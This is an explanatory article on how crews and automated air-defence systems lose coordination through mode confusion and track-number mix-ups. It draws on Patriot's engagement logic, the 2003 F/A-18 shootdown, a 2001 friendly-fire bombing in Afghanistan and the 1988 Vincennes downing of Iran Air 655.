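# How Human Operators and Autonomous Weapons Lose Coordination

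## What a crew and its weapon system have to coordinate

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to defend ships, bases and cities against attacks too fast to handle by hand. These weapons still have crews, who choose where to put the weapon, enter data about friendly and hostile aircraft, switch it on, watch it work and may stop it. The crew and the machine share one task, and they stay coordinated only while the machine is doing what the crew believes it is doing and intends it to do. Otherwise, the weapon can destroy the wrong aircraft or fail to fire at the right one, even when all its parts are working.

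The American Patriot air defence system, in service since 1984, is a good example because much about its operation is public. Patriot shoots down aircraft and, in later versions, ballistic missiles. Its basic unit, the battery, has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station, a windowless shelter on the back of a truck. During a battle, the control station is the only part of the battery with people in it. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and another makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion headquarters with similar consoles coordinates up to six batteries.

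### One engagement, from search to impact

Suppose a jet is approaching a defended airfield. The steps in this example come from the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual that predates Patriot's upgrades against ballistic missiles.

The radar stays still while the battery's computer steers its beam electronically across an assigned sector. When an echo holds steady, the computer opens a *track*, a record of one detected object with its number, position, course and identity. It reports the track to the battalion, where a second computer checks whether other batteries are following the same object. The crew has little to do at this point. It can narrow the search sector, but the U.S. Army advised against this because a smaller sector can only delay or prevent detection. The battalion needs to know when a battery narrows its sector. Its operators get an alert,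 but the sector lines on their main display don't move.

The computer next identifies each track by adding up points. A track gains points for friendly signs, such as flying in a safe corridor, and loses points for hostile ones, such as appearing unexpectedly at low altitude. Every few seconds the computer turns the total into a label: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The radar can also challenge an aircraft electronically, and a valid coded reply makes the track a "true friend" at once, whatever its score. The crew chooses among three fixed sets of point values (for peacetime, heightened alert and war), and people draw the corridors and zones during set-up. An operator therefore can't judge a label without knowing which set is active and which corridors are switched on.

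Whether the computer may automatically fire on a track depends on both the track's label and the weapons control status, which higher command sets. Under "weapons free" the computer may engage hostile and unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight" only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it may not engage any, although an operator can still engage a hostile track by hand. Different blocks of airspace can have different statuses at the same time.

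If the jet is eligible, the computer works out how long the battery can wait:

*time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the missile*

If a jet is 60 seconds from the airfield and a missile needs 25 seconds to get there, that leaves 35 seconds. A negative result means the jet could arrive before the missile. The crew lists the places worth defending and gives each a priority from 1 to 8. The calculation covers only the active places on that list. Even the battery's own position is included only if someone has entered it.

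The computer then queues all eligible threats, ordered mainly by the priority of the threatened place and the missile's flight time, and recalculates the queue every second. When the order changes, a track number blinks on the console, but the operator still sees the old order until they press a switch to refresh it.

For each target in the queue, the computer also predicts where a missile launched now would meet it and how long it will take for that point to be where a hit is likely. Once there is an order to fire, the computer checks the target's eligibility again, picks a launcher, reserves radar time for guidance and sends the target a final identification challenge. A valid coded reply cancels the launch. If the challenge equipment is unavailable, the computer skips this check and continues toward launch, so an operator who relies on the check has to know whether the equipment is working.

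After launch, the radar picks up the missile and the computer steers it towards the jet by radio. In the final phase, the missile receives radar energy reflected from the jet and sends measurements back to the ground, where the computer corrects the course until the fuse sets off the warhead. A later Army text, *Patriot Air Defense System*, gives the same sequence and describes a newer missile, the PAC-3, which has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). One way is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroys any missile in the air but also ends all searching and tracking, so the crew loses sight of every other aircraft.

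### The two engagement modes

Patriot's operating mode determines whether an operator or the computer gives the order to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the computer does everything up to ranking targets in a queue, but Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, the computer takes targets from the queue itself, and Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can set a review period of 0 to 30 seconds, which is the minimum time a target must stay in the queue before an automatic launch. If the period is set to zero, the operator has no guaranteed time to stop the launch.

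Both modes show a countdown in the same column of the same display, but it reaches zero when a good shot becomes available in semi-automatic mode and at launch in automatic mode.

Researchers classify such arrangements by a person's place in the control loop. A person is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for approval of each engagement, *on the loop* if the machine proceeds without approval but the person watching can stop it, and *out of the loop* if the person cannot intervene in time. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses these three types of control to compare how much damage a failing system could do before anyone corrected it. Patriot's operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Whether an operator is on the loop or out of it, however, depends on the people as well as the mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at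 the Army Research Laboratory, concluded after more than 35 years of work with Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

Writers also disagree about where autonomy begins. Hawley uses "autonomous" only for systems in which nobody can intervene, and calls a system under loose supervision "near-autonomous". *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses "automation" for predictable, deterministic systems and "autonomy" for less predictable ones, but adds that users cannot always tell the difference. Patriot's 1987 rules were fixed and deterministic, but in automatic mode it was still an autonomous weapon as defined above, because nobody had to act between activation and launch.

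Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service, guidance to crews ruled out the automatic mode. Three years later, in 1987, the U.S. Army called it the preferred mode because it expected intense air attacks. These accounts may both be right, since the Army could have changed its view in between, and Hawley also describes a school of thought within the Army that favoured automatic operation from the start.

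The argument against Patriot's automatic mode is that its designers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely, and the mode leaves operators few points at which they can influence an engagement short of stopping it. The mode's advantage is speed. Even Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in each step, and that a crew facing many of them at once needs a high level of automation.

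### Supervising instead of controlling

Automatic mode changes the operator's work from control to *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals, watches an automated process and intervenes when needed. The term comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies his list of the supervisor's functions to air defence: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. For a Patriot crew, "teaching" means entering corridors, defended places and identification criteria. The crew therefore makes much of its contribution to the decision to fire on the jet before the jet appears. After that, the operator still has to monitor the system and intervene when needed, and can do neither well without understanding what is going on.

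That understanding is called *situation awareness*. The researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. With the jet, the first level is seeing a track labelled hostile. The second is realising that it is on the route allied aircraft use to come home. The third is foreseeing that in 20 seconds it will be close enough to engage.

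An operator of an automated weapon needs the same three levels for the weapon. Besides seeing that the console is in automatic mode, the operator has to work out that, with launchers ready and a hostile track in the queue, the next event will be a launch. The operator can observe hardly any of this directly. As Puscas describes, operators monitor, deactivate or override a weapon through the interface, meaning the screens, switches and software between person and machine. A crew in a closed shelter can't see the jet or the launchers and has only the console and the radio.

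### Stages and levels of automation

An engagement consists of many decision functions, the separate steps that either a person or a machine performs, so calling a whole weapon "automatic" or "manual" is too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts such functions into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level.

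Sheridan also devised a well-known ten-level scale for the third stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. At level 10 it acts without regard to the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at about level 5 and its automatic mode at level 6. If the review period is set to zero, automatic mode is close to level 7.

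| Stage | In a Patriot engagement | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Search and track | Computer | Computer |
| Analysing information | Identify, assess, rank | Computer, or operator for identification | Computer, or operator for identification |
| Selecting an action | Order the engagement | Operator | Computer, unless the operator stops it |
| Carrying it out | Pick launcher, launch, guide | Computer | Computer |

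Changing the engagement mode alters only the third row. Identification has a separate setting, and under manual identification every track stays unknown until an operator labels it. A crew can therefore combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The operator then approves every launch but is largely left out of the analysis behind it, because the computer has already labeled the track. This is one reason why a rule requiring human approval can provide less human control than it seems to.

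It makes sense to automate some stages more than others. Nobody could calculate guidance corrections by hand while a missile is in the air, but a mistake in identification may kill an allied pilot, and the decisive fact may be something the crew heard on the radio. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do instead of merely taking work away from them. They wanted designers to weigh how reliable the automation is, what happens if it fails, and how it affects the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skill. They would keep people actively involved even if performance fell somewhat short of what full automation might reach in theory.

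The model is useful for mapping who does what, but it may not predict how a crew will behave, since two crews with the same settings can supervise very differently. In a reply to Kaber's comments, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe operators of complex systems and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in practice.

### What counts as a loss of coordination

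*Loss of coordination* is a mismatch, large enough to change the outcome, between what the machine is doing and what its operators believe, intend or do. Operators of a complicated system are probably always a little wrong about it, and a queue on the screen that lags the real one by a second usually harms nobody. The mismatch becomes a loss of coordination when it leads to a launch that would not have happened without it, or prevents one that would have.

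One of Patriot's documented rules shows how this can happen even when every component works. Suppose the jet is allied. The pilot has switched off the equipment that answers challenges, to avoid giving away the aircraft's position, and has left the safe corridor to shorten the route. Patriot is in automatic mode under "weapons tight", and the computer labels the track hostile. An operator who has heard that allied aircraft are returning doubts the label and presses the "unknown" switch. Under "weapons tight" the computer does not automatically engage unknown tracks, so the operator expects Patriot not to fire at the jet while someone checks.

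Most labels that an operator assigns override the computer's, but during automatic identification "unknown" clears the existing label and lets the computer assign a new one from the track's history. The history has not changed, so a few seconds later the computer labels the track hostile again and the launch goes ahead. Labelling the jet a friend, or ordering the battery to hold fire on it, would have prevented this. The radar measured correctly, the software followed its specification and the operator pressed the intended switch, but the operator understood "unknown" differently from how the computer used it.

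A malfunction, in which a machine fails to meet its specification, is different from a loss of coordination. If a missile does not ignite, and the crew sees the fault report and uses another launcher, the missile has malfunctioned but coordination is intact. Scharre uses a broader term, "loss of effective control", for any case in which a system stops behaving as its operator intends, whether because of a malfunction, a software error, hacking, changed surroundings or human mistakes. The narrower term, loss of coordination, is more useful for studying crews, because replacing a faulty part does not help an operator who has misunderstood a working one. A malfunction can still cause a loss of coordination if the crew fails to notice it.

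The Patriot operator in the example was right about the aircraft but wrong about the machine. This differs from ordinary human error, which can happen without automation, as when a gunner looking through binoculars mistakes an allied aircraft for an enemy. The computer applied a scoring rule that people had written to criteria that people had entered, and was not pursuing aims of its own.

Coordination can fail when operators mistake the system's mode, as happened before a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, or when they have a different aircraft in mind from the one the computer is tracking. They may also lose awareness of the situation after watching the system work for a long time, or be unable to understand why it selected a target. Even a crew that understands everything may have too little time to respond or too many machines to watch.

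## Not knowing which mode the system is in

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to events and commands, such as Patriot's automatic or semi-automatic mode. *Mode confusion* is believing that an automated system is in one mode when it is in another. It can lead to a *mode error*, an action that would have been right in the mode the operator had in mind but has a different effect in the actual one. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* attributes these errors to the person and the machine together, because they require both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

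### Surprises in the cockpit

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from airliners. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots work with flight computers through the 1990s, and *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarizes what they learned from simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They call it an *automation surprise* when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something the crew did expect. The problem starts earlier, when the crew is mistaken about how the automation is set. Crews seldom notice the mistake on their displays and usually discover it from the aircraft's behavior, such as when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which may leave too little time to recover.

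Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users don't fully understand how it works in different situations, and its displays give weak feedback about what it will do next.

In a simple device, a mode changes only when somebody changes it. A flight computer may also change modes when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, when its speed becomes unsafe, or as a side effect of an input meant for something else. Such a side effect contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, this input also switched the computer to "open descent", a mode that put the engines at idle and ignored any programmed altitude limits. The pilot probably did not realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier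 altitude, and so had no reason to expect the mode to change. The crew discovered the change about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to speed up from idle and prevent the crash.

Experience on the aircraft does not reliably prevent mode errors. In a simulator experiment from the same period, 20 airline pilots, 14 of whom had flown the type in service, explained how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, so the procedure they described would work above 64 knots but might fail at 40. One of the other four could not explain why disconnecting was necessary. The pilots were only answering a question, however,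 and in a real emergency some might have held the levers back by hand, as two of them suggested.

### The shootdown of 2 April 2003

Mode confusion probably contributed to the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, during the invasion of Iraq. Less than two weeks earlier, a Patriot battery had destroyed a British Tornado. Hawley recounts that commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

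On 2 April White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Patriot registered a ballistic missile, which according to Hawley was a false track caused by radar interference. The tactical director, who supervised engagements from the battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement and decide afterwards whether to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

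Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, published a summary in December 2004 that gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. With each report, operators at all three places grew more confident. The Post reports that the command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

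If that is right, the shootdown was not a case of mode confusion, since the crews got the launch they asked for and were wrong only about the target. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of an NBC story, quotes the summary's narrower wording. According to the summary, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two interceptors launched, and the staff had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This fits an order about launcher readiness, which the Post may have read as an order to fire.

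The track's origin is less clear. In 2017 Hawley attributed it to interference, but his earlier review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), described the jet as misclassified, much as Central Command did. His account of the order deserves weight because his team read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, but it is still one expert's reconstruction, and the full inquiry reports were classified.

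An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed enough evidence was available after the launch for the director to terminate the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was obvious hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts may be true if senior commanders rejected the board's recommendation.

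The board and Hawley were partly judging different moments. The board faulted the director for not stopping a missile in flight, while Hawley was explaining the order that released it. To stop the missile, the director had to notice a launch that nobody had ordered and then doubt the track behind it, with little time to do either. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot radioed that he had seen two launches and tried to evade them, and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who already know the outcome find it hard to see why nobody put the available data together. This supports Hawley, but it doesn't show what was on the director's screen, and the board had evidence that outsiders cannot check.

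### The engagement as a state machine

A *state machine* is a description of a system as a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. The version here is a deliberate simplification of Patriot. It has three variables: the engagement mode (automatic or semi-automatic), the launcher status (standby or ready) and the track class (ballistic missile or none). It leaves out the review period, the weapons control status, the queue and much else. Its rule for firing is:

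*launch if track = ballistic missile, and launchers = ready, and (mode = automatic or an operator has ordered the engagement)*

The director's intention, as Hawley describes it, suggests a stricter rule:

*launch if track = ballistic missile, and launchers = ready, and an operator has ordered the engagement*

| Event | Mode | Launchers | Track | What the machine does | What the director expects |
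|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries put launchers on standby | Automatic | Standby | None | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Patriot reports a missile | Automatic | Standby | Ballistic missile | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Director orders launchers to ready | Automatic | Ready | Ballistic missile | Launches | Waits for an order to engage |

The two rules give different results when the system moves from standby to ready while a missile track is present. If nobody orders an engagement, the machine launches in only one of the eight combinations of the three variables, when it is in automatic mode, ready, and has a ballistic missile track. Under the director's rule, it would never launch without an order.

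The standby procedure made the mistake harder to discover. Under either rule, launchers on standby would not fire at any track, so nothing the batteries did in that condition could have corrected the director's belief. The procedure also meant that only standby was preventing an automatic launch, so the order to return to "ready" was, as Hawley puts it, tantamount to an order to engage. If the director had given the same order a minute earlier, with no missile track present, nothing would have fired immediately.

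Hawley leaves open whether the director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the heat of the moment, what the order "ready" would trigger. The first possibility is mode confusion in the strict sense. In the second, the director might have named the mode correctly if asked, but did not connect it with the order. Similarly, three pilots in the takeoff experiment knew how the automatic throttle behaved but did not apply that knowledge. A label reading "automatic" on the director's screen would help with the first problem but perhaps not the second.

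### Searching for mismatches before anyone uses the system

Designers can look for such divergences in advance with *model checking*, in which a computer tests each state that a system can reach against a requirement. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the automated system and the operator's *mental model*, or working idea of how the system behaves, as state machines. The computer then searches for any sequence of events after which the two behave differently.

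For the simplified Patriot, the search starts with both descriptions in automatic mode, with launchers on standby and no track. The computer applies each possible event to both descriptions and compares the results. Neither a missile track nor an order to bring the launchers to ready produces a difference on its own. The computer then tries a second event from each new state. Once both events have occurred, in either order, the machine launches but the director's version does not. The search outputs this two-event sequence, which shows a designer how the accident would happen. A person can find the sequence by hand among eight combinations, but a system with 30 two-way settings would have about a billion combinations.

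Rushby intended the results to show where designers should consider changing the system, the training materials or the procedures. Rushby, Crow and Palmer had proposed the same kind of comparison for cockpits in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (1999). Both descriptions have to include how crews actually use the equipment. Patriot's designers could have checked automatic mode thoroughly and still missed this sequence if they treated standby as a maintenance setting rather than a safeguard. Commanders adopted the safeguard during a war, so someone would have had to repeat the check within days.

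The greater limit is that somebody has to know which mental model operators hold. Rushby suggested taking it from human factors experts or training materials. But a model drawn from a Patriot manual might well have contained the correct rule, and the search would then have revealed no mismatch. The director's version became known only after the shootdown. A fixed model also doesn't represent a person who knows the rule in a classroom but forgets it under pressure. An imperfect model is still worth checking, because a mismatch between the system and the model taught in standard training is likely to mislead many of the people who received that training. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with simulations of pilots and automation, again to find surprises early in design.

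### A GPS receiver in Afghanistan

An American bombing in Afghanistan on 5 December 2001 is harder to classify. A B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb that struck American special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. Rhem (2001), in *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds*, reported three Americans dead and 19 injured. Counts of the Afghan dead range from five to about 25.

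*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), published three months later, gave the fullest explanation. It reported that an Air Force controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost. The controller had already done this in minutes and seconds for a strike by a Navy jet. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so the controller calculated the position again and recorded it, but then the battery died. With a new battery in, the receiver came back on showing its own location, and the controller read those coordinates to the bomber crew. The change of format may have hidden the error, because the same latitude looks different when written as 31°45′ and as 31.75°, so a glance at the earlier figures would not have exposed the wrong ones.

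The account is plausible but thinly sourced. Loeb relied on one unnamed senior defence official. Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives the same explanation, also from unnamed officials, possibly including Loeb's source. The two stories differ on the airman, whom Loeb calls a combat controller and the Los Angeles Times places in a less highly trained group. Central Command declined to comment to Loeb, and Lawrence Journal-World's *Death of U.S. soldier in Operation Anaconda investigated as friendly fire* (2002) shows that its review was still open a few days later.

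If the reports are accurate, this may have been mode confusion. Harel, in *Combat fire support*, argues that it was. In his analysis, the receiver had one mode for acquiring targets and another for navigation, and the battery change switched it to navigation by default. As in the cockpit incidents, the device changed state without a direct command, and its display looked much the same afterwards. But the news reports mention no such modes, only a receiver that shows its own position when it starts up. The controller was wrong about which place a correct number described, not about how the device would carry out a command.

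This is probably better described as a mistake about reference, brought on by an unnoticed reset, and the distinction affects the remedy. Harel proposes an alert whenever the receiver changes mode by itself, which would help under either description. He also proposes that the bomber crew report the intended point of impact so that the troops on the ground can check it. If the crew had only read back the coordinates, the controller might have compared them with the same wrong display and approved them. A distance and direction from friendly troops would have been more useful, because the distance would have been close to zero. The bomb was not an autonomous weapon, since people chose its target and it flew where they sent it.

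### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes. Without an automatic mode, the director's rule would have been correct. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot away from a fully automated philosophy and towards a "man-in-the-loop" one. This would slow engagements, and crews need speed most against ballistic missiles. Counting modes can also be misleading, because Patriot has only two engagement modes, but in April 2003 launcher status worked like another one by determining whether a missile track led to a launch.

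Designers can instead announce a change of mode, or warn of what an action is about to trigger. The tactical director would have benefited from a warning that a launch would follow as soon as a launcher became ready. The warning would have had to appear at battalion headquarters, where the director was, and not only at the batteries. Such messages also take attention. Woods and Sarter observed that people have more to monitor and communicate as a situation gets worse and moves faster, so automation tends to require attention when they have least to spare. One complaint they heard from pilots about their automation was "Stop interrupting me while I am busy."

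People may also ignore the message. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its automatic steering. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver switched the function on. Kahn and colleagues judged the effect unclear, and American regulators opened a new investigation the following April. The problem was more that drivers were inattentive than that they mistook the mode, so the case is weak evidence about trained crews, but it is a reason not to assume that a clearer warning will change what people do.

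A confirmation step goes further, because the machine does nothing until someone agrees. After the war the Army added such a feature to Patriot, called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators must explicitly consent to an engagement while the feature is on. In the simplified state machine, this replaces the actual firing rule with the director's. An order to bring the launchers to ready would then only ready them, which makes Weapon Safe a better safeguard than standby launchers. However, operators must also keep track of whether it is on. An operator who wrongly believes it is on can get an unwanted launch, and one who wrongly believes it is off may wait for a launch without giving the consent it requires.

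Consent also takes time. If a crew has ten seconds left in which to launch, a confirmation that takes 12 comes too late. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, imposed a much slower form of confirmation. The units could no longer engage, even in self-defence, without specific approval from Air Force controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. American units launched no more Patriots during that campaign and, luckily, had no more ballistic missiles to stop.

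A confirmation step might not have saved White either. Two batteries had reported the same missile, and the command centre staff believed they had to intercept it quickly. If Weapon Safe had been on, the launch would not have been automatic, but the director might well have decided to fire.

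## When the crew and the system refer to different aircraft

The controller in Afghanistan gave the bomber crew correct coordinates for the wrong place. Air defence crews run a similar risk with track numbers. Even operators who know which mode the system is in can ask a sensible question, get a true answer and be misled, because the track number they used belongs to another aircraft.

People rely on *common ground* to make sure they are referring to the same thing. Common ground is the knowledge that participants in a joint task share and can each assume the others have. The psychologist Herbert Clark developed the idea in studies of conversation. Two people at a radar screen can say "that one" only if each can tell which dot the other means, and they usually check this by pointing, nodding or repeating the words. A track number lets people who cannot see each other refer to the same object,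 as long as the number identifies the same object for everybody and they all find out when it changes.

A computer stores a link between a number and a record, and applies each command to whichever record has that number at the moment. It does not detect when the operator probably means a different aircraft. Crews can therefore be wrong about which object a label refers to, or they can agree on the object but misidentify it.

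### How several reports become one track

Warships in a group exchange their tracks over a data link, so that each crew can see what the other ships' radars detect. If two ships detect the same aircraft, each computer opens its own track under its own number, and every screen in the group would show two aircraft unless the computers merged them. Each computer therefore compares incoming reports with its own tracks. In its simplest form, the test is:

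*same aircraft if the reported positions are less than d miles apart, and course, speed and altitude roughly agree*

Choosing *d* is difficult. An aircraft flying at 380 knots covers more than six nautical miles a minute, so a report that is ten seconds old is about a mile out of place even if both radars measured perfectly. If *d* is half a mile, one aircraft may get two tracks. If it is five miles, the computer may merge an airliner with a fighter flying nearby. Correcting for expected movement helps, but less so when aircraft turn. Two aircraft that fly close together can also blend into one echo, and when they separate the radar may not show which is which.

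When two track numbers are matched to the same aircraft, the system keeps one, and one ship takes responsibility for reporting the track to the others. The dropped number can then be given to another aircraft. Matching makes the screens tidier, but a person who has memorised or written down the dropped number is not automatically told the remaining one.

### The two track numbers of Iran Air Flight 655

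On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later *Vincennes* launched two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had detected and tracked the aircraft, but the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire and turned the firing key.

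Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains a timeline based largely on tapes of the Aegis data. It shows what happened to the two numbers:

| Time (GMT) | Track 4474 | Track 4131 |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner, as numbered by *Vincennes* | – |
| 06:48 | *Vincennes* drops the number | The airliner, as numbered by the frigate USS *Sides* |
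| 06:51 | A friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, reported by HMS *Manchester* | The airliner, climbing past 7,000 feet |
| 06:52 | The same strike aircraft; a *Vincennes* operator opens its record for five seconds, and the track disappears about 40 seconds later | The airliner, climbing past 9,000 feet |
| 06:54 | – | The airliner, above 12,000 feet when the missiles launch |

The computer on *Vincennes* was correct to merge the two tracks at 06:48, because both ships had detected the same aircraft. It then adopted the other ship's number for it. At least one person in the control room, the tactical information coordinator, later remembered the change.

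Rogers may not have known about it. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, relates in *The Fog of War* that the captain asked for an update on 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the American jet, which was descending toward an aircraft carrier, but the airliner was climbing. A question that included a direction and distance would have exposed the mistake immediately, because the airliner was about 20 miles to the north-northeast and the jet was 110 miles to the southeast.

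### The reported descent

The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from 900 feet at first detection to 13,500 feet when the missiles struck. Its speed in the timeline never exceeded 385 knots. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed air information to the senior officers over an internal voice circuit, began to report that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05.

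Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and looked for the cause in the crew. Navy medical specialists advised him that stress and fixation on the task may have led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 coming to attack. This explains why a false report would have seemed believable, but it doesn't explain where the falling numbers came from.

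The investigation also offered a simpler possibility, that listeners mistook the ranges the coordinator called out for altitudes, or that the coordinator mixed up the two readings on the console. In his endorsement, the head of Central Command described the reports as a fall of 1,000 feet per mile. That fits a mix-up with range, because ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles would give that rate if heard as thousands of feet. In that case, the crew had the right aircraft in mind but mistook its range for its altitude.

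The confusion over track number 4474 may be another case of the crew and the system referring to different aircraft. Two aircraft had that number, one after the other. The investigation ruled out a "track crossover" because two objects never had the number 4131 at the same time, but that doesn't rule out a mix-up over 4474. The best evidence for a mix-up is probably the speeds two operators remembered for the supposed attacker, 445 and 450 knots. These are far too fast for the airliner but very close to the 448 knots recorded for the strike aircraft.

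The timing fits this explanation less well. Track 4474 had left the ship's system by 06:53:44 at the latest, so nobody could have read its altitude from a console during the final reports to Rogers. But it could still have started the belief that the aircraft was descending. One operator recalled announcing a decrease in altitude when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away. That was around 06:52, when both tracks were in the system. The operator did not give a track number.

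Rogers later made a slightly different claim, that the reappearance of 4474 on the displays added to the impression of an incoming threat and contributed to his decision. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, however, he had already announced his intention to shoot before the aircraft came within 20 miles, and by his own account 4474 reappeared at about that point. This is evidence against the claim that 4474 prompted his initial decision to shoot. But Rogers held his fire at 20 miles and turned the key more than a minute later, so the reappearance could still have influenced his final decision to fire.

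The available records do not resolve this. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his air warfare adviser did at their consoles, and the internal circuit was not listed among those the ship was recording. The investigation's timeline does not include the exchange that Cox describes. A mistake over 4474 is plausible, but Cox describes it with more certainty than the published evidence supports.

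Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information had determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

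### A reply from the wrong place

A better-documented mistake about reference led to the belief that the airliner was an F-14. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF), which Patriot also uses, is a system of electronic challenges and replies. Only military aircraft use Mode II replies, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The U.S. Department of Defense found that the airliner transmitted a Mode III code, 6760, throughout its flight.

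On *Vincennes*, the identification supervisor selected the airliner on the console as it took off and challenged it. The equipment accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which an operator had to update by hand as the aircraft moved. The supervisor did not update it for almost 90 seconds, so the console kept displaying replies from around the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. The console displayed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The weather that day helped such signals travel unusually far.

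The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached the label "F-14" to track 4131 on the large display. Everyone who looked at the display then understood which dot was meant, but the label was false. Aegis kept a separate record that tied each transponder reply to a track, and for 4131 it contained only the civilian code. One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. No one reconciled the two descriptions before the launch.

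Crowe argued that the false Mode II reply was not critical, because the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft on that course in much the same way. He may be right about the rules, but the label probably had some effect on the crew, who a few minutes later interpreted every ambiguous report as the behaviour of a fighter.

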